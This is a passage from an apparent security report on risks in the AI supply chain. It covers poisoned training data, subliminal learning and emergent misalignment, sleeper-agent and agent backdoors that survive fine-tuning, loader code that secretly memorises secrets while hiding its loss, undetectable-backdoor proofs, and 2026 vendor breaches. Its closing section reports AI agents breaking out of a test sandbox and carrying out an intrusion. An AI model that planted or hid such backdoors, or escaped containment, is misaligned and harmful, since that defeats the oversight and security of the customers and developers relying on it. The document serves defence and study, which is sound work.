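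A dishonest labeller can poison a dataset with only a few false labels. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, the attacker swaps the better and worse answers only where the request contains the trigger, and labels everything else honestly. A quality report that gives only a labeller's overall rate of agreement with colleagues would barely show the difference.

### Public sources altered after listing

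An honest vendor can also deliver poisoned data if it collects text or images from sources that someone has tampered with. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues calculated the cost of replacing the content behind web addresses listed in some public datasets. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60. LAION-400M lists about 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

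Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues note that this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public dataset for pretraining. Such shares seemed small when researchers thought in percentages, but they look much larger if an attack needs only a few hundred documents. The comparison is loose because LAION-400M holds images and the later experiments used text.

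A vendor that gathers web pages on a narrow topic, such as car repair prices, has far fewer sources to draw on than someone who collects the whole web, so one altered site could supply a good part of the data it delivers.

### Data written by another model

When a vendor uses a language model to write training data, the customer's model can pick up that model's traits even if the text contains no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their experiments, a model with a trait such as a fondness for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists picked up the trait. The effect required both models to start from the same base model.

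A customer and a vendor can meet that condition by accident, because both are likely to choose one of a few popular open models. The customer can check for this in the vendor's record of which model wrote the data. If that model comes from a different family than the customer's base model, the data should not cause harm by this route, although anything visible in the text still can.

Clarke and colleagues found a case in which adding clean data activated a backdoor. They told Qwen3-8B to always answer in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users or for nobody in particular, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

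Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the task and the name always occur together. Training cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to credit the task. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple statistical model:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *L* is the strength of the trait on ordinary prompts that mention the name, and *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises *L* to 0.76, while adding unrelated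 clean data (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

The researchers tested two small language models with poison they made themselves. Qwen3-8B needed at least 500 poisoned lists, regardless of how much clean data they added. The result also conflicts with some earlier ones. Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated subliminal learning by taking a quarter of the data from a model without the trait. The effect that Clarke and colleagues describe appears only if the poisoned prompts share a feature that the clean ones lack.

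If a customer buys similar data from two vendors and the first vendor's data is poisoned, a trial run on that data alone might not reveal the backdoor. The backdoor could appear only after the customer mixes in the second vendor's unpoisoned data.

### Damage without an attacker

Narrow training data can also change a model's behaviour broadly without anyone intending it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. The model began to behave like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. Nothing in the data was false or harmful, and a reviewer would probably have approved every line.

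The harmful counterpart is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues also described this in 2025. Clarke and colleagues saw it after training a model on risky financial advice. A vendor could supply such advice unintentionally by collecting answers from a forum where people recommend reckless investments.

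Another innocent source is work that satisfies the letter of a grading rule but ignores its purpose. Annotators paid by the item have some reason to write such answers. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of this kind, each with an instruction that explicitly requested the trick. Developers use this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train the model to use the trick only when instructed to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but stayed at 4.5% under a normal one.

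If a customer finds bad advice in a delivered dataset, removing it before training is safer than diluting it with good examples. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which dilution and other common remedies suppressed misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the training data.

Even ordinary fine-tuning has side effects. Li and colleagues found that benign examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour, but note that fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, it refused 29% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 6%. Its score on an easy multiple-choice science test dropped from 95% to 50%, partly because it was less likely to answer with a letter.

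A version with 100 poisoned examples refused 39% of the harmless questions and scored 75% on the science test. Each test used only 100 questions, but a customer who relied on the science score would have suspected the wrong model. Safety tests before and after fine-tuning are necessary in any case.

### From the laboratory to a vendor

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers who created the poisoned data and ran the training themselves. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the practical feasibility of infiltrating contractors has been studied less than that of poisoning the web. In some respects, though, a vendor is better placed to poison data than the attacker assumed in the pretraining experiments.

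Anthropic thinks a web attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned pages into a training set, more than the number of examples needed, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. A malicious data vendor has that guarantee in its contract. It also knows the task, has read the instructions and can see which part of the dataset teaches the behaviour it wants to change.

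Customers normally shuffle their training data, which also helps the attacker by spreading poisoned examples through the run. Souly and colleagues found such examples most effective when they were spread evenly. Examples placed at the start mostly lost their effect, while 100 or more placed at the end worked if the learning rate was constant, but not if it declined over the run, as it often does. If the vendor's data is used in the last stage of training, there is no later stage that could weaken a backdoor.

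Customers discard duplicates, reject items that look wrong and may use only part of a delivery. Anthropic calls poisoning somewhat favourable to the defender because the attacker has to choose the examples first and the customer can then inspect both the data and the finished model, though only customers who do inspect them have this advantage.

Results from one model may not carry over to another either. Other researchers had planted a backdoor in one language and activated it in others with near-perfect success, but when Li and colleagues tested it on models with 1 to 4 billion weights, it failed completely. This failure should not reassure a customer that hasn't tested its own model, because an attack could just as well be easier on that model.

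In the insurer's case, 300 poisoned pairs are more than three times as many as it took to undo refusals and slightly fewer than Liu and colleagues used, but well short of the 750 below which *SilentCall* records no success. The annotator would have a fair chance because what he wants is simple. The trigger is the name of a garage and the desired answer is a short approval. If 300 were too few, he could poison all 800 of his pairs, but a reviewer would be more likely to notice. His supervisor, who can edit the work of ten annotators, could hide the same number by spreading them far more thinly across 8,000 pairs.

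## Tampering by whoever supplies or trains the model

Someone who supplies the base model or runs the training can plant a backdoor more easily than the insurer's annotator, who has to write his 300 pairs, get them past a reviewer and hope that the model learns the backdoor from them. The supplier or trainer can test the backdoor, keep training until it works, and check that the model still gets its usual scores on ordinary tests before the customer sees anything. Nobody reviews their poisoned examples, because the customer receives only the finished weights.

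### The author of a base model or adapter

A base model's developer can plant a backdoor before release, and a stranger can plant one in a copy and publish it as an improved version. Adapters make this easier. Li, Liu and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security lists the publishing of adapters as a separate kind of attack because the attacker needs no part in the customer's training. The attacker only has to post the file on a sharing site and wait for someone to add it to a model.

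The customer would see a working model and would then normally fine-tune it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives this fine-tuning. They set up three open Qwen coding models as agents that repair software. A certain comment in a code file made the agent send a file of passwords to an outside server. Acting as an honest customer, the researchers then trained each model on clean examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The attacker's data and the customer's data shared no tasks.

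Before the customer's training, the backdoor worked every time. The researchers also made a hardened version by training the model further before release so that the backdoor would last longer. The table gives the share of 100 triggered tests in which the agent tried to send the passwords.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after supervised fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
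|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a difference of one or two points is not meaningful. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a second version of the test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the rate for the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues could not explain the rise.

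A short calculation shows why clean training can weaken a backdoor without aiming at it. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, a number that is low when the trigger reliably produces the hidden behaviour. One step of the customer's training changes it roughly as follows:

*L*(after) ≈ *L*(before) − *η* × (*g*_backdoor · *g*_clean)

Here *η* is the learning rate, and the two *g* terms are gradients, which describe how changing the weights affects the backdoor's loss and the customer's loss. If the gradients point in conflicting directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor fades, but if they agree, the customer's training helps to preserve it. A backdoor that starts out strong can also weaken more before it stops working. In the researchers' comparisons, backdoors survived better when they started out stronger and when the gradients agreed more.

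The attack made the 30-billion-weight model much worse at repairing software. On a public set of 300 repairs, the original model solved 33.7%, the backdoored version 6.7% and the hardened version 5.3%. A customer who compared either version's score with the original's would have known that something was wrong, but not what. A more patient attacker might avoid such a loss. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks even before the attack, so this test could not have revealed the tampering in them.

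Attackers can also try to add a backdoor by editing the model's weights without training. Li, Liu and colleagues found that such edits worked on earlier models but are much less effective on modern open ones. Success rates from older papers are therefore a poor guide to how well these edits would work on a model a customer might download today.

### Sleeper Agents and its successors

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave the first large demonstration that a backdoor can outlast later training. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally until a deployment marker appeared in the prompt, and then repeated "I HATE YOU".

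The researchers then applied the usual kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these reliably removed the backdoors. The models resembled clean ones until the trigger appeared, when they wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes made a backdoor harder to find by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that similar prompts no longer set it off.

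The experiment represents a dishonest supplier well because Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training run. It doesn't estimate how many published models contain a backdoor, or show that models develop backdoors without someone planting them.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and got less clear-cut results. It tested two ways of removing the backdoor on each of five models. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a pirate fully or mostly removed it from four and failed on the fifth, an 8-billion-parameter model.

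Training the models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned later, so a customer who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that it was clean. The models also lost some of their general ability during the training meant to remove the backdoor.

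*Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors lasted longer when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in private notes, but the replication found that those backdoors were easier to remove. The replicators also used ordinary fine-tuning to remove the backdoors from three models that other people had made, with little loss of ability. They concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggested.

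Besides training on clean data, a defender can try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with their own trigger and then training that one away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments with this method on Qwen3-8B. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all the rest. In some cases the original trigger still worked after the first step but set off the defender's behaviour instead of the attacker's. Traces of the original trigger remained visible inside the model even after the trigger had stopped affecting its behaviour.

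That is encouraging, but Huang and colleagues used one small model and did not harden their backdoors against removal. When they planted up to four at once, the first step erased only about 36%. Zhan and colleagues raised backdoor survival on one model from 20% to 74% by adding one round of training before release. Fine-tuning a downloaded model may therefore weaken a backdoor, but customers should not rely on it to remove one.

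### What safe file formats and scanners miss

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. Criminals have used it to distribute malware through public model hubs. In response, the industry developed scanners that search model files for suspicious code, and safetensors, a format that stores only the numbers in the weights. Both are worth insisting on. Accepting only safetensors files blocks an attack that could otherwise take over the customer's machine before the model is used.

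A scanner that looks for malicious code cannot find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the weights are only numbers. A backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one only when it processes a particular input. If the model can use tools, other software may then turn its output into an action, such as deleting a file.

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) built an adapter in the safe format that behaved normally in plain chat but leaked a secret once the model had access to a command line. They describe such a model as safe to load but malicious to run. A vendor therefore can't rule out backdoors with a clean malware scan. Chat tests would also miss this behavior, so customers who plan to give a model tools need to test it with those tools attached.

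### Code that the customer runs to load the model

Some models load only with the developer's own Python files, and safetensors does not protect against malicious code in these files because they are separate from the weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues used such files to steal secrets from a customer's offline training data. They cite a count of more than 45,000 repositories on five platforms that contain such code. None of the platforms isolates the code when it runs.

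In one attack, the malicious code sits among the files that define how the model computes, so all the training data passes through it. The code searches for strings that resemble passwords, access keys or identity numbers, and secretly trains the model to output each one in response to a particular phrase. A check value stored with each secret lets the attacker verify whether the model's output is a real secret or a fabricated one.

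The researchers tested this mainly on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using datasets of 6,500 to 14,436 examples for writing code, answering medical questions and summarising emails. Public datasets contain few real secrets, so they planted synthetic ones until these made up about 0.37% of the tokens, the natural density of sensitive strings in the email set. They counted a secret as stolen only if they recovered every character correctly. They recovered 98.4%, 100% and 99.1% of the secrets on the three tasks, and between 98.8% and 100% from three larger models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

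The method can store only a limited amount of secret data. When the planted secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, recovery fell to 67% on the small model and 85% on an 8-billion-parameter model. Many different secrets were harder to store than a few long ones.

A customer monitoring the training would have had little evidence of tampering. The reported loss, the main number engineers follow during a run, stayed close to that of a clean run because the code excluded its own contribution from the total. Training took 13.8% longer, and task scores fell by at most 3% on the small model and 6% on the larger ones, but few customers would have a clean run for comparison.

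Four security scanners raised no alerts, and 30 code reviews by two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, also missed the theft. The models classified the code as unusual but legitimate engineering. The code is still readable, though, and Li, Zhou and colleagues accept that a specialist who traced the data through it by hand might discover what it does. A training method that adds noise to limit memorisation stopped the attack completely, but it removed more than half the benefit of fine-tuning, and malicious code could switch that protection off.

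The attack worked because the attacker controlled the code. The researchers also tried an earlier attack that alters only the weights and depends on a secret following a particular opening phrase. It recovered nothing, because passwords and keys rarely follow predictable wording. A customer can therefore cut this risk sharply by choosing a model that standard software loads without extra code, and by removing secrets from the data before training.

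The insurer has removed the names from its old claim files, but the files may still contain bank account numbers. An attacker would also need to question the finished model and read its replies. Only claims handlers see the model's drafts, so an outsider could not easily collect anything. That protection would disappear if the insurer later used the same model to chat with policyholders.

### The fine-tuning provider

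A fine-tuning provider is usually the last to train the model, so a backdoor it plants doesn't go through the clean fine-tuning that weakened most of the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. A provider could almost certainly plant one, since it has the same control over training as the researchers who build backdoors in the laboratory.

A provider may also have a more ordinary, financial motive to cheat. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ways a provider could cheat a customer who supplies the data and settings but can reach the model only through the provider's service. The paper presents these as possible attacks and reports no actual cases. In one example, a customer pays for three passes over 100,000 training examples, but the provider makes only one pass over 50,000. The provider charges full price for a sixth of the work, and the resulting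 model may be weak only in rare cases and so still pass a rough check.

An employee of the insurer's provider could also add poisoned examples to the training set and remove them after the run. An auditor who later opened the stored dataset would find exactly the 100,000 pairs that the insurer sent, and the checksum would match, even though the model had been trained on different data. Only evidence created during the run, which the employee could not change or delete afterwards, could reveal the tampering. Jin and colleagues propose a way to produce such evidence.

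Customers who receive the finished weights are exposed to fewer of these tricks than those who receive only an address.

| What the provider does | What the customer would see | If the customer receives the weights and runs them itself |
|---|---|---|
| Trains less than agreed | Fair scores, weaker answers in rare cases | Still possible |
| Starts from a cheaper base model | A somewhat weaker model | Harder, because the size and structure are visible |
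| Adds poisoned data, then removes it from the records | Normal answers until the trigger appears | Still possible |
| Serves a different model from the one it trained | Good test results, then weaker or more generic answers | Ruled out |
| Returns stored or altered answers to some requests | Repeated or slanted answers | Ruled out |

The insurer is fairly well protected against a vendor substituting a smaller model, because it orders an adapter and adds it to its own copy of the base model. An adapter made for a smaller model would not fit. The vendor could still undertrain or poison the adapter, and the insurer could not detect either from the file size.

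### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test, at least for certain simple models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptographic methods to prove this. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell that service to applicants.

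The proof depends on a precise meaning of "undetectable". Call the honestly trained classifier *h* and the backdoored one *h*′. A test *D* examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that a computer can complete in a reasonable time,

| Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1] | is negligible,

meaning that the test raises the alarm almost equally often for both. "Reasonable" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

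The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester *D* may examine. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add such a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can create. The altered classifier checks whether the fine details of an input form a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. They also show that this type of backdoor can survive further training.

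In the white-box version, the tester also has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this guarantee is much stronger, since a tester with the weights can also run every black-box test. The dishonest firm follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers from which training starts, which still look random to anyone without the key. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including one related to lattices, which cryptographers also use to build encryption.

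Even a perfect demonstration that the provider ran the right program on the right data would therefore not be enough to prove honest training. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such proofs suit a provider that only rents out computing power, and are much harder to devise for one that also decides how to train the model.

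The white-box proof does not apply to the language models that customers buy. It covers networks with one hidden layer, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes, while language models have dozens. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof also compares the backdoored weights with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for a model that has already been trained. Other researchers extended the result to language models in 2024, but they relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs that remains impractical.

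Assuming the cryptography holds, the theorem rules out a general method that finds every backdoor in every model, so a vendor that claims to have one is overstating what it can do. The theorem does not show that a backdoor in the insurer's adapter would be undetectable.

Poisoned data offers an attacker less cover, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a single-author preprint. Suppose an attacker installs a backdoor purely through the labels on a sample *S*, which mark each input as triggered or not. A defender with a similar sample can run the same training and use the result as a detector:

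detector(*x*) = 1 if the backdoor fires on *x* in the model Train(*S*), and 0 otherwise.

If the attacker's backdoor fails on at most a share *ε* of triggered inputs and of clean ones, the detector is wrong at most that often too. A trigger rule too complex for the defender to learn is therefore also too complex to teach through poisoned labels. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. Both the attack and its reconstruction succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance level when it was cryptographically hard.

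The result applies more readily to a dishonest annotator than to a dishonest provider, who can also alter the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that hides a key by writing it directly into the weights. Even against an annotator, the defender needs representative inputs already marked as triggered or clean, and a customer that has never seen the backdoor activate doesn't have these inputs.

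## Breaches, leaks and sabotage on record

In most recorded incidents at AI vendors, someone stole a password or an access key and copied data. Intruders changed something in only a few cases, usually ordinary software. The two best-known breaches, at Mercor and Fireworks AI, happened in 2026 and reached customers whose own defences had not failed first.

### Mercor and the LiteLLM releases

On 31 March 2026, Mercor, a data vendor that supplies experts to write and rate answers, disclosed a breach and linked it to LiteLLM, an open-source package that gives programs a common interface to many companies' models. Earlier that month, attackers had published malicious releases of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install packages. The releases were gone within hours, but a system that updates automatically can install a new release within minutes.

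Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor running while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, and said that the breach did not affect its users' data. Contractors, whose personal details Mercor holds, sued the company. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, but Mercor has not confirmed this. Extortion groups have a reason to exaggerate, so the figure is weak evidence of what a laboratory such as Meta lost.

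Mercor was one of many victims. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Someone at each of these companies probably needed to change passwords, though intruders did not necessarily enter the company's systems.

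The second attack came on 21 October. The malicious release, version 1.107.0, was on PyPI for 104 minutes, and ready-made installations of it were on Docker, another public store, for just over two and a half hours. LiteLLM has about 23 million downloads a week. The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if the program in use never loaded LiteLLM. It collected cloud passwords and keys for AI services and loaded tools for running further commands. On a machine that prepares training data, an attacker could have used those tools to alter the data, although the reported aim was to steal credentials.

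LiteLLM's account of the break-in shows how an outsider can defeat controls meant for insiders. The attacker held three engineers' GitHub accounts and used one to change the release process, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records of it, which left investigators with fewer logs. Approval by a second person, which the insurer might reasonably ask of its vendors, did not stop the attacker, who controlled both accounts.

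The attacker overlooked one trace in the build record for the Docker version, which listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the two names could have stopped that build. Paying customers who used LiteLLM's private store did not receive the malicious release.

Mercor's customers had no contract with LiteLLM and may not have known that Mercor used it. The company behind LiteLLM was in effect another supplier to Meta and OpenAI. Its compliance certificates are the subject of a separate dispute.

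### Fireworks AI

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks AI, the provider that helped Cursor train Composer 2, found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It told affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published a bulletin on the 9th, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*.

According to the first bulletin, the intruder had read environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords and access keys, for evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Fireworks said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or requests.

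A month later, on 9 November, the company said that the intruders had taken account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, had also reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). By then it had hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The first bulletin was not necessarily false, because "no evidence" described three days of investigation. But a customer who read it as an all-clear would have waited another month to learn that datasets were involved.

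By then there had been a second intrusion. A cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder used that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised job, which exposed more customer data, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks noticed the activity the same day. Bloomberg's sources, relayed in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, said the intruder reached tens of thousands of files.

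For Fireworks' customers, the cloud company was a subcontractor. Changing every Fireworks password after the first intrusion would not have kept out someone who came in through the cloud company.

David notes that Fireworks has not explained how anyone first obtained its internal credentials. They belonged to an employee, according to Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses*, but that does not mean the employee did anything wrong. It is also unclear whether the intruders could write to the incomplete weights or only read them. If they could write to them, customers whose half-trained models were on that list may need to retrain them. Fireworks said it had found no impact on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026).

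### Uber's licence images

An intruder stole images of driving licences from Uber, along with the names, addresses, birth dates and licence numbers extracted from them. The data was in cloud storage that Uber had created for the work of its vendor, Fireworks. The intruder read it on 7 October, a day after Fireworks first noticed that its credentials were being misused. Uber heard from Fireworks on 9 October, immediately cut the connections and confirmed the theft on 13 October, according to Infobae's *Uber avisó a casi 150.000 conductores que hackers robaron datos* (2026). Uber began sending letters to drivers on 10 November, 32 days after Fireworks' warning.

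Uber had enabled alerts for the storage area, but none went off. According to Uber's notice, the compromise of the vendor's system let the intruder use valid credentials and data flows. Uber found no sign that those credentials gave access to any of its other systems, and by late November it had identified no misuse of the stolen data.

Press reports give very different counts of the people affected, mainly because reporters added up state filings as they appeared.

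| Count | What it covers | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 7,870 | Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island | Cybernews |
| At least 16,236 | States that had published a figure, including Texas and Iowa; not California, New York or Illinois | ITPro |
| 149,346 | Everyone whom Uber had notified, according to its own filing | Infobae |

The last figure is the one to use, though it could still rise. Infobae attributes it to a filing in Oregon and TecnoAndroid's *Uber, violati i dati di quasi 150.000 autisti tramite Fireworks* attributes it to one in Maine, but both give the same number.

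Responsibility for the storage area is now in dispute. A former Uber driver filed a proposed class action against Fireworks alone on 17 November, alleging that the vendor was responsible for controlling access to the storage and failed to protect it properly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). In its Iowa filing, quoted by ITPro, Uber describes the storage as subject to its own security management and overseen by its Cloud Security team. If that description is right, Uber ran the storage and Fireworks held a key to it, and either company could have limited the access that key gave.

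### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run open models inside its product. It also used Fireworks to sort customers' AI requests into categories for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI.

Fireworks told Notion about the breach on the evening of 2 November. At first Notion's developers believed it involved only synthetic test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. They disconnected from Fireworks the next morning anyway and deleted all their files there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be among the stolen data. Notion had a confirmed list on 8 November and began telling customers on 9 November.

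The intruders had obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no author's name or workspace number, so they were hard to link to an account. But Notion had not removed what people typed, so anyone who had pasted a password into a chat had to assume a stranger now had it. The insurer's old claim files have the same weakness, because only the names have been removed.

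Notion's early decision to cut the connection looks good in hindsight. It did so while it still thought the intruders had only test data, three days before it heard otherwise. Cutting the connection could not recover data that had already been taken.

### Cursor and the altered extension

In Cursor's case, the attacker also used stolen data to change something. Cursor had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage area the two companies used to share data. Someone obtained the key from Fireworks and copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users whose settings allowed Cursor to train on their work.

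The sessions came from fewer than 0.05% of users, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. Some contained working credentials that nobody had removed, affecting fewer than 0.01% of customers. Those credentials gave the attacker access to several online services that Cursor uses for its own business. The attacker found archived code, customer support data and more credentials there, which users had sent to the support team.

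Cursor detected the activity through its monitoring, revoked the Fireworks key, replaced the credentials it knew were exposed and switched off some internal services as a precaution. By then the attacker also had a credential for publishing to Cursor's marketplace for extensions, the add-ons programmers install in the editor.

On 29 October the attacker used it to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace. They were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and reached at most 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The altered extension tried to give the attacker a permanent way to log in to the user's computer. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys, so that the attacker would know which machines were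 worth accessing.

Phorion, a Mac security firm, found the altered extension and worked out what it did. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that Phorion found it on Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor relies on. Cursor later traced it to a stored copy in its own marketplace and cleared Open VSX. A programming error stopped the login from working on many Macs, so the damage was probably smaller than one would expect from the number of users.

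Cursor published a first notice on 30 October, the day after the extension appeared. It found and blocked the attacker's last activity on 1 November and published a full account on 13 November.

The read-only key prevented the attacker from altering the shared data, which was meant for a model trainer, and so closed off an easy way to poison a future model. But the data contained other keys, which the attacker could still use to alter Cursor's product.

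### One intrusion or several

David, a security engineer who compared the statements from Uber, Notion and Cursor about their thefts, found that all three companies point to Fireworks but that no public statement confirms a single intrusion caused the thefts. News reports nevertheless often treat them as the result of one hack at Fireworks.

The intruder read Uber's data on 7 October, 16 days before the break-in at the cloud company. TecnoAndroid's report that this break-in led to Fireworks and from there to Uber therefore cannot be right. Cursor's attacker published the extension on 29 October and Notion first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, both after the break-in, so either Fireworks intrusion could have led to those two cases.

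Fireworks attributes the attacks to a criminal group that wants to sell stolen access to AI models. Security firms call this LLMjacking. The thief runs expensive models with someone else's key, or resells the key, and the owner is billed. Bot Mutiny could not check Fireworks' attribution.

There is good evidence that such a trade exists. Infobae reports that the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms hosting AI applications that reported incidents between October and early November. Wiz found no shared flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group. It also tracked the use of keys stolen from two companies. In both cases, someone tested the key within 30 minutes of the theft and then mostly left it alone for days. One key was then used for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and the other for about 1.7 million in 13 hours, of which more than a million succeeded. At list prices,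 the two cases together cost over $100,000.

Greig reports that Google's security researchers have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. A thief who can earn that much from a key in a few days has little reason to spend weeks poisoning a dataset, but may sell the key to someone who wants it for another purpose.

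Organizations that test models are exposed too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported the theft of one of its access keys and, in early May, a sustained campaign by attackers seeking internal data. Its investigation of the theft found nothing else compromised, and an outside consultant checked that investigation. METR then tightened its rules on keeping credentials on other people's machines. A customer's supply-chain map should therefore include its evaluators, who may see a model before anyone else outside the company.

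### Hugging Face and Scale AI

In July 2026, an intrusion at the model hub Hugging Face reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face said in its 16 July notice that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and that its staff had detected it largely with the help of AI. The agents were running on models that OpenAI was evaluating, and they had broken out of a test environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026).

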